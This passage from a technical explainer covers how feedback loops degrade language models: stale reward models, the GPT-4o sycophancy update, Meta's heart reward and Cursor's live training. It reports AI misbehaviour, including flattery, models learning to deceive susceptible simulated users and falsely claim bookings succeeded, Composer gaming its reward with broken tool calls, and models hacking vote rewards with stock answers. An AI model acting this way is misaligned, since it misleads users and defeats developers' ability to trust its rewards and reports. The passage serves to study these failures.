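On comparisons taken from finished conversations, the September model lost most of its advantage over guessing within a month, then got no worse. When annotators chatted with the model and judged each reply, the September model matched their judgments 60.8% of the time on its own batch and between 50.0% and 51.3% on later ones. Adding new data restored the accuracy each time without lowering it on older batches. The product also changed during those months, so changes in the model's answers may not explain the whole drop.

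Discarding too much old training data can also make a model worse. Meta trained the third RLHF version of Llama 2 only on the best answers sampled from the second, and that version became worse at writing rhyming lines. Later versions also learned from the best answers of all earlier ones, which Touvron and colleagues say fixed the problem. They noticed the decline by reading the model's output and gave no figures for it. This is still a documented case of repeated updates making a model worse at something, although the cause seems to have been a narrow choice of training examples.

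### Four rounds with a simulated rater

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi extended the simulated-rater experiments of Gao and Coste from one round to four. In each round, they collected comparisons of the current model's answers to 1,000 prompts, fitted a small reward model to those comparisons, and trained a 410-million-parameter language model against it.

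In the first round, quality collapsed once the language model reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. By the fourth round, quality no longer collapsed at similar distances. Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked best, partly because it provided more data. But versions of the experiment with a fixed dataset size also avoided the collapse, so newer comparisons helped even without more data. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

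Results depended heavily on which model each round started from. Starting from the original supervised model every time, as Bai and colleagues had done, was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average quality score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though its reward model was fitted to newer comparisons. Wolf and colleagues think the long training had left its answers too uniform for it to improve further. Blending the weights of the old and new models worked better on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

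This supports a version of the claim about degradation, since fresh feedback came too late to correct a model that had already degraded. But the conditions were harsh, with tiny models and a KL penalty of 0.0001, a hundredth of the penalty that stopped overoptimization in Coste's ensembles. The simulated rater also had no bias relative to the experiment's standard of quality, so the results don't show what happens when fresh feedback is misleading.

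### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User reactions are free and always concern the current model, so they may help when existing comparisons are outdated. However, they measure satisfaction more than quality.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

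In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It then described the training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

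An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen without any fault in the main signal. Suppose it gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user-rating signal gives them 0.2 and 0.9. If the rating signal has weight $w$, the totals are

$$\text{candid: } 1.0 + 0.2w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.9w$$

The flattering answer scores higher overall once $w$ exceeds $0.4/0.7$, or about 0.57, even though the main signal still ranks the two answers correctly.

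OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update may have combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial by itself. This is more cautious than the popular explanation that thumbs-up ratings ruined the model. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Neither account reports an experiment that trained the same model with and without the new reward, so how much user ratings contributed is unknown.

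The tests before release had mixed results. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the evaluations and the A/B test. But its A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers and usage patterns, and a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on these measures whether or not its advice has improved.

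The update changed the model's default behaviour, which is one of the five outcomes that people call "worse". Nobody has shown that the model lost any capability, and OpenAI's offline evaluations included mathematics and coding. The new system prompt reduced much of the harm overnight without changing the weights, so the model could evidently still give more balanced answers. OpenAI had plenty of ratings but no way to measure whether an answer was good or just pleasing.

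### Changing only the weight on user reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta of a kind missing from OpenAI's accounts. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark an answer with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

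| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations for no reason, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's message was unclear. Both models trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

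Adding the new reward diluted the old ones, although their weights didn't change. With hearts weighted at 0.3, helpfulness fell from 70% of the total weight to 54%. The 28% increase in hearts was small in absolute terms, about 28 more per 100,000 messages, because only about one message in a thousand received one. The helpfulness scores came from another reward model, so their 16% drop suggests less useful answers but doesn't establish that the model lost a skill.

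Across ten earlier models, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users actually gave. But Meta had not trained any of those models directly for hearts, so the correlation could not show what would happen once a model started to exploit the predictor.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Flattery and needless goodbyes are visible to every user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could instead learn to treat a few susceptible users badly and everyone else well. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, on the reactions of simulated users. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from answers rated individually as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. After each round, they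 collected conversations with the updated model and trained it again.

The simulated users asked for emotional support, help with a booking, advice about a risky choice or views on politics. Other language models played these users and supplied the ratings. In the booking task, the software always returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to react badly when told about it.

When every user gave exploitable ratings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, agreed with extreme political opinions, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

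Williams and colleagues then changed the emotional-support task so that most users were sensible. Each conversation began with a short description that portrayed the user as independent or, in a minority of cases, as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Only the gullible users approved of harmful encouragement. Even when they made up 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving properly with the rest. This happened even when the description did not call these users gullible, so other cues were enough.

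Having a majority of sensible users does not protect the model, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose 98% of users are sensible, and approve of honest advice 80% of the time and harmful advice 5% of the time. The other 2% are susceptible, and approve of honest advice 30% of the time and harmful advice 90% of the time.

| Model's advice | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest to everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful to everyone | 6.7% |
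| Harmful only to the susceptible 2% | 80.2% |

The majority's ratings strongly discourage harmful advice in general, but they do not affect conversations with users whom the model can distinguish from that majority. A model that gave harmful advice only to those users would look like a small improvement in an A/B test. Paid raters are harder to exploit this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

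The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only in part. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations that it classified as harmful before each update. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of booking. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed after the training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they were no different from the original model's.

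The experiments used simulated users who were designed to reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues concede that one of the tasks was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful advice always had a good experience and rated the chatbot better for it. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour in these tasks. The results show that models can learn through this kind of training to identify and exploit susceptible users, if those users reveal that they are susceptible. The experiments can't measure how many such users a real product has or how often those users leave ratings.

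### Training on live products

Some companies now routinely train on user signals and report gains. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes the fastest cycle. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that Cursor turns developers' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards, updates the weights and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The tutorial site Daily Dose of DS dates this account to March 2026. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the feedback concerns the current model rather than an earlier version.

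In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The company reported these figures itself, without error margins. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, although deciding to keep an edit in a working program takes more thought than clicking on a heart.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor's software discarded examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, such as the tool for reading files, so the model learned to make broken tool calls to avoid a bad reward on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then began counting those examples as failures. Later the model learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it lost reward for bad code but not for code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell sharply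 until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with on a live product, because people trying to get work done are a stricter test than a benchmark. That is plausible for code that visibly fails. But neither of these tricks had to fool users, because both exploited the rules Cursor used to turn users' behaviour into rewards. A user may also keep an edit with a mistake nobody has found yet.

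Meta has a longer record with its chat characters. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch increased engagement in A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. Engagement can rise without any improvement in quality, but other measures improved too. Between the second and eighth versions, the share of answers that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, as judged by a language model.

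Version 12 was the exception. Regularity of use barely changed, and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Before release, a reward model fitted to user conversations had scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, fitted to conversations with internal testers, had scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the first reward model. One visible symptom was heavy emoji use. The upward trend resumed over the next three versions, so one bad round didn't start a lasting decline.

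Version 7 also did worse than Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 70B on standard tests. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, it scored 50.5% against Llama's 68.0%. But version 7 preceded the public launch, so ratings from the wider public are unlikely to explain the gap.

### Catching a bad round

The direct way to fix an outdated reward model is to train it on new comparisons, and the prompts should be recent too. When Meta trained the same model on prompts from conversations with its latest version instead of older prompts, use rose by 10.6%. Pooling old and new comparisons worked well for Meta and for Wolf and colleagues, though Nie and colleagues attribute part of this success to annotation guidelines that barely changed.

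Developers can also limit how much user reactions count. Meta considered them too noisy to be the main reward for training its chat characters, so it based that reward on trained annotators' judgements. It ended up using predicted thumbs-up reactions and replies only to select training examples. After version 12, it also set a limit on optimization. The reward model should prefer a new version's answers no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. If the lead in reward score were the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would give a lead of 0.41 points for 60% and 0.88 for version 12's 70.7%, about twice the ideal. Meta also treats a wide gap between its two reward models as a warning. Comparing them requires no new human judgements but, like an ensemble, misses biases the models share.

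OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This would address the right problem, but Han and colleagues found that long-term signals, such as whether a user comes back, are much harder to predict from a single answer.

Release tests need better labels than training does. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a set of comparisons, then trained reward models on the labels in different ways. When tested against one annotator's choices, the reward model that scored answers one at a time barely seemed to improve, with accuracy going from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%, even when the training labels came from single annotators. A developer with few careful judgements may therefore do better to save them for testing, at least when the question is as subjective as how engaging an answer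 is.

A/B tests are imprecise when the reaction they measure is rare. Even with a million prompts for each version, the 95% confidence interval for Meta's 9.7% increase in hearts ran from about 0.7% to 18.7%. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) adds that users change their prompts in response to the model. A new version can score better by leading people to ask for things it does well, without answering any given prompt better. A short test can also overrate a new version if people are drawn to it because it is new, or underrate it if they need time to discover what it can do.

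After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI said it could block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

If a bad version is released anyway, the developer can restore the previous one, provided it has kept the weights. The failed recoveries in Wolf and colleagues' simulation suggest that the next round of training should also start from a sound version. Both steps depend on someone noticing the problem. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, when it was already reaching ChatGPT's users at large. If a model misled only the most susceptible 2% of users, the other 98% would have nothing to report, and those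 it misled might give it thumbs-up ratings.

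## AI judgements in place of human feedback

User ratings are cheap but often misleading, and careful human judgements are expensive, so developers increasingly get feedback from language models instead. The judge can be a separate model, which applies the standards for good answers it learned in its own training. It can also be the model being trained, grading its own work, which helps if grading an answer is easier than writing one.

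Two other substitutes involve no grading. For questions with a short final answer, a developer can sample many answers from the model and reward those that match the most common one. This majority vote provides information that a single attempt doesn't. A developer can also reward the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gives to its own words. This adds no outside information, so it helps only to the extent that the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

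### A separate model as judge

In *RLAIF*, a 2023 paper from Google, Lee and colleagues trained one summarising model on human comparisons and another on comparisons labelled by a large language model. People preferred each to the starting model about 70% of the time, and liked the two equally in a direct comparison. A later version of the paper reported gains even when the starting model did the labelling itself, so the labelling model doesn't always have to be stronger than the model being trained.

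Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, split the crowdworkers' comparisons in HH-RLHF into two parts and removed the human labels from one. They trained OPT-125M, a model with only 125 million parameters, on the labelled part and used it to label the other. They then trained larger models with DPO on that second part, once with OPT-125M's labels and once with the original human labels.

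Labels from the small model, OPT-125M, gave slightly better results than human labels for all seven larger models. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, scored 6.91 on a separate reward model when trained on OPT-125M's labels and 6.69 when trained on human labels. In a test on the smallest of the seven, labels from GPT-4, which was given only a prompt, did worse (4.52) than labels from OPT-125M (4.84) or people (4.63).

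A likely reason is that HH-RLHF's human labels are so inconsistent. Random mistakes in the labels partly cancel out in training, so the small model can be more reliable than the individual raters it learned from. The useful information still came from the human-labelled part of the data. Tao and Li also measured quality with a reward model and GPT-4, not with human judges, and either may score responses higher for the same features as the small model does.

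### A model judging itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues at Meta had a model grade its own answers instead of using a separate judge. They first used a few thousand human-made examples to teach the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer prompts and to grade answers out of five. The model then wrote and graded several answers to each new prompt, and the researchers used DPO to train it on pairs of its best and worst answers. After two rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval benchmark had risen from about 10% to 20%.

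However, AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, and the answers more than doubled in length over those two rounds. Some of the gain may therefore come from such judges' known bias toward long answers. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the improvement would last.

Self-grading is easier to trust when checking an answer is much simpler than finding one. In the number game Countdown, finding a way to combine given numbers to reach a target takes a search, but checking a solution takes only arithmetic. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on 4,000 of these puzzles, using the model's own judgements of its answers as the reward. The reward's accuracy dropped at around step 200, when the model began to exploit its own grading, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. The true success rate rose throughout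 training.

This worked only when the model followed the grading instructions well. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two grading prompts, while the version without instruction tuning learned with only one of them.

### Majority vote on two questions

In each round of majority-vote training, the model answers a question many times, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. Attempts that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. GRPO or a similar algorithm then makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the next round uses the updated model.

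He and colleagues work out where one round would lead if the model optimized its reward fully. If the commonest answer has probability $p$ and the KL penalty has strength $\beta$, its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This multiplies the odds of the most common answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and reduces the probabilities of all other answers proportionally, whether or not the most common answer is right.

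This example uses two questions and $\beta = 1$, so the odds grow about 2.7-fold each round. The model answers question 1 correctly 60% of the time. On question 2, it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 20%.

| Round | Question 1, right answer | Question 2, popular wrong answer | Question 2, right answer | Average reward | Average accuracy |
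|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 50% | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 80% | 73% | 16% | 77% | 48% |
| 2 | 92% | 88% | 7% | 90% | 49% |
| 3 | 97% | 95% | 3% | 96% | 50% |

The reward rises by 41 points, but accuracy rises by only 5. The model now solves question 1 reliably but rarely solves question 2. The chance that at least one of eight attempts at question 2 is right falls from 94% before training to 21% after three rounds. Measured by $J$, the vote is a perfect checker for question 1 but scores −0.71 on question 2. Real training takes only a small step in each round, so it moves in the same direction more slowly.

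*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also proves that this kind of training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is true. When the sample is small, chance can also decide the vote. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these sampling errors from cases like question 2, in which the model's usual answer is wrong. Taking more samples reduces sampling errors, but a wrong usual answer generally can't be detected without outside supervision.

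### Gains on unlabelled test questions

Majority voting has nevertheless produced some large improvements. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on test questions without showing them the answers. Each model answered every question 64 times, with the most common answer used as the label, and then learned from 32 of those answers. The table gives average accuracy before and after training. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

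| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Some of the Qwen2.5-Math gains are suspect, because even random rewards raised that model's MATH-500 score by more than 20 points. But Llama improved too, and so did DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which had already been trained extensively for reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 51.7% to 69.2%, although that contest has only 30 questions. On MATH-500, training on votes worked nearly as well as training on the true answers.

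A developer could also leave the weights alone and take a vote among the model's answers to each question. A vote among 1,024 answers from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, while single answers from the trained model averaged 68.1%, according to He and colleagues. (They label the test AIME 2024, but the trained model's score is the one that Zuo and colleagues give for AMC.) In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) compared votes before and after training and found a noticeable but fairly small gain.

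Zuo and colleagues point out that a model can do better than the votes it started from because rewards can be mostly correct even when labels are mostly wrong. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most didn't match the wrong label, and so correctly received a reward of 0.

This explanation is weaker than it looks, because mostly correct rewards can still push a model towards a wrong answer. Suppose 5% of the answers to a question are right, 15% share one mistake and the other 80% are scattered wrong answers. The vote correctly gives no reward to the scattered 80%, but it rewards the shared mistake, so GRPO makes that mistake more likely. The improvement has to come from questions where the vote is right, or from something that carries over between questions.

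There is good evidence that the effects of training on majority answers carry over to other problems. He et al. trained a small Qwen3 model on 32 problems for which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose. The model can't have learned the right answers to those 32 problems from the votes, so the gain more likely came from general habits, such as finishing an answer in the required format.

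### What happens in longer runs

The gains often don't survive long training on many questions.

| Study and model | Training questions | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398, mathematics | Majority vote | Peak at 400–600 steps, then decline |
| He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | About 17,000, mathematics | Majority vote, most stable settings | Collapse at about 1,000 steps |
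| He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 128 or fewer, mathematics | Majority vote | Stable for 600 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 1,024, science | Majority vote | Brief gain, collapse after 500 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1,024, mathematics | Majority vote | Improvement without collapse |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1,024, mathematics | Self-certainty | Collapse after about 200 steps |

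The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained peaked at about twice its original accuracy, which was 75% of the final accuracy of a model trained on true answers. Then its reward and its KL divergence from the starting model suddenly jumped, while its accuracy on other tests collapsed. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which is the easiest way to make its answers agree with each other.

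Qwen2.5-3B learned the same trick in the April 2026 study by Rahman and colleagues. At step 846 it answered 0 to every question shown and received full reward. One question asked how much sugar to add to a solution, and the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. The failure is clear, but the paper shows the falls in test scores only as curves, with no table of their size. Its appendix also lists only 496 updates for every run, which doesn't fit an example from step 846.

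He and colleagues tried the usual safeguards, tuning the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per question, but nearly every setting still ended in decline. The KL penalty delayed the collapse by about 40 steps. Taking more answers per vote made the label more reliable but made the collapse come sooner. Runs with 32 answers collapsed within 180 steps, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data.

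Small sets of questions are safer, probably because the model soon settles on one answer to each question. All the rewards in a group are then equal, so GRPO has no signal to train on. With thousands of questions, the model keeps meeting ones on which its answers disagree, and giving the same stock answer to everything becomes the simplest way to remove the disagreement. This would explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on tests of 30 to 500 questions, had so much more success than the longer studies.

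The starting model also matters. Under deliberately harsh settings, He and colleagues trained seven models and counted the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct. The count ranged from 14 to 195, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from training on true answers. Larger models in the same family collapsed sooner, though the largest had only 8 billion parameters. Rahman and colleagues found that the extra training which helped a small Llama model tolerate wrong answer keys also let it improve with majority votes.

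### Confidence as the reward

Self-certainty, the best-known confidence reward, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary, averaged over the answer. A model that strongly favours one token at every step scores high. Other confidence rewards are based on low entropy, another measure of how concentrated the probabilities are, or on the probability of the whole answer.

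Each formula can be exploited in a different way. He and colleagues found that rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because every added token multiplies that probability by a number below one. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because a phrase the model has just written is easy to predict again.

They also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, its most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more certain of it. The other three changed, and in the examples the paper describes, two of them went from wrong to right.

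The results for self-certainty as a reward conflict. It led to collapse in every setting that Rahman and colleagues tried, but He and colleagues found that performance declined about as slowly with it as with majority voting. The second group tuned the settings for each reward separately, which may explain the difference. Their stable runs gained little.

A collapse caused by training on confidence may do more lasting damage than one caused by voting. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares models before and after they collapsed on mathematics. Those trained on confidence also got worse at programming and general knowledge, while those trained on votes scored about the same as before, apparently because they had learned only to put a stock answer at the end of otherwise sound reasoning. The sugar problem fits that explanation, but the random text that Shafayat and colleagues saw doesn't, so a voting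 collapse can also destroy the reasoning if it goes far enough.

### Model collapse from imitation

"Model collapse" usually means the decline that occurs when developers train each model in a series to imitate the previous model's text, with no reward involved. Shumailov and colleagues popularized the term in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They fine-tuned OPT-125M on Wikipedia articles and trained each later generation on the previous one's output, and the text deteriorated into nonsense.

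The loss starts with rare material. If one passage in 1,000 mentions a certain subject and a model writes 1,000 passages for its successor, the chance that none of them mentions it is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

A successor trained from scratch on those passages cannot learn about the subject, and neither can any model trained on its output. Common material replaces the missing subject, and each generation of models adds its own mistakes.

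Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in every generation with adding the new text to everything collected so far. For linear regression, a simple statistical model that they could analyse exactly, the error caused by noise after $n$ generations is proportional to

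$$n \;\text{ with replacement} \qquad\qquad 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2} \;\text{ with accumulation}$$

After ten generations, the error is ten times its original size if each generation's data replaces the earlier data, but only about 1.55 times if the new data is added to the old. With accumulation, it can never exceed 1.65 times. Experiments with small language models showed the same contrast. Shumailov and colleagues had already found that keeping a tenth of the original data greatly reduced the damage. Meta used a similar remedy for the Llama 2 version that got worse at rhyming.

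Another remedy is to select generated text with an outside checker. Feng and colleagues showed in *Beyond Model Collapse* that this can prevent the decline, even if the checker makes some mistakes. They tested it on a matrix calculation and on news summaries.

Shafayat and colleagues call it an open question how much of this applies to training with rewards, since reinforcement learning doesn't simply copy the model's output. In their experiment, a reward for agreement produced the stock answers, and adding old text to the data would not remove that reward.

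### What a substitute has to add

In each of the successes, the feedback contains information that the trained model doesn't already act on. A judge trained on human comparisons reflects what people preferred. A Countdown check applies arithmetic that the model can do but didn't use when it wrote the expression. A majority vote is more accurate than a single attempt when the right answer is the most common one, and training makes the model give that answer on the first try. Once the model does so every time, the vote adds no new information, and any further rise in reward has to come from something else.

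Several methods make better use of the model's own answers. Wang and colleagues' method updates more cautiously on questions where a few different samples could have changed the vote. It matched or beat the strongest earlier voting method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards all information about the losing answers, some of which may be right. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes, so that training can be adjusted before the right answer disappears. But if a model consistently prefers a wrong answer, its own samples can't reveal the mistake.

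*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong answer that a model gives often can gain votes from one round of training to the next, and shows that checking answers with a tool can sometimes overturn it. The tool's result doesn't depend on how often the model gives the same answer. The method works only for questions that a tool can check, which excludes much of the open-ended work for which good human judgements are scarcest.

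Keeping the labels fixed as the model changes also helps. Shafayat and colleagues took all the votes from the original model before training and did not update them. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy, presumably because giving the same answer to every question would match very few of the fixed labels. Another run used only the one-third of questions on which the model's answers were most consistent. It kept improving through three passes and did about as well as training on true answers to the full set. Neither change required human labels, but both depend on a starting model whose usual answers are mostly right.

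### How many human labels are enough

A small number of true answers can prevent most of the damage from voting. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their 17,398 problems, about 174, and used the known answers only to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on those problems peaked at nearly the same step as on the other tests, so stopping there preserved almost all of the gain. If a model solves 40% of 174 problems, the standard error is about 3.7 points, which is too large to find the exact peak but small enough to detect a collapse easily.

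The figure comes from one model and one collection of contest problems, where anyone can check an answer by comparing numbers. For open-ended answers, each of those 174 labels would need an expert's judgement, and the experts would have to avoid the mistakes that the model's judge makes. The labels also did not raise the peak, which stayed at three quarters of what training on true answers achieved.

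## Poor fine-tuning data and lost abilities

Supervised fine-tuning, which usually comes before training with votes or rewards, uses answers written by people or other models, whereas the later training uses the model's own answers. Fine-tuning minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model would write the example answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. This trains the model to copy every example, including any mistakes.

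Good examples are at least as hard to get as good judgements. But in two papers from 2023, models trained on very few examples did well, which suggests that a shortage of data is not enough to make a model worse.

### Small sets that beat large ones

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples and named the result LIMA. They took 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples whose answers came from an OpenAI model. Crowdworkers compared answers to 300 test prompts and tended to prefer LIMA's to those of the Alpaca-trained model. They rated LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

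LIMA's examples were fewer and better, so that comparison can't show which difference mattered. Zhou and colleagues tested the two separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, with ChatGPT grading the answers. With 2,000 examples in each case, filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples didn't raise it further. They concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and skills in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it a style of answering.

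In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) filtered the Alpaca set. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. In a human study with 160 prompts, the model trained on those examples beat the model trained on all 52,002 on 63 prompts, lost on 33 and tied on 64. Training on a random sample of about 9,000 examples gave much worse results, so the gain came from removing bad examples and not from having fewer.

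More good examples still helped, as models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of the filtered examples did worse than the one trained on all 9,229. However, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, models trained on the filtered set scored about two points lower than those trained on the full set. Adding good examples therefore helps or makes no difference, but adding bad ones can cancel the benefit of the good ones.

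### Tests with more data

Later work has confirmed that training on a well-chosen subset can beat training on the full dataset. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models trained on a selected tenth of the data beat the full-data models on nearly every evaluation. In *Follow the Features* (2026), Swift and Psounis found that training on only 100 Alpaca examples beat training on the full set by 1.59 points on a score that combined a chat benchmark with standard tests. As with AlpaGasus on MMLU, though, the full set still did better on the standard tests alone.

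Choosing the right examples becomes harder at the scale that developers use. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used several published methods to select 326,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million. Most methods did worse than a random draw balanced across the sources. One method favoured examples whose answers were hard to predict from the question. It scored high on the AlpacaEval chat benchmark (57.4) but only 17.0 on SQuAD, a reading test on which the balanced random draw scored 87.9. The best method chose examples similar to a small sample of the target tasks, and matched training on the whole pool with about 6% of the data.

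The results of some published comparisons of small datasets can also change with the training settings. In *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) compared LIMA's examples with the 1,000 longest in Alpaca under 16 combinations of settings, and either set could come out ahead. Most of the studies they surveyed made only three passes through the data, but 15 passes gave much better models, so a dataset can look poor just because the model was trained on it for too few passes.

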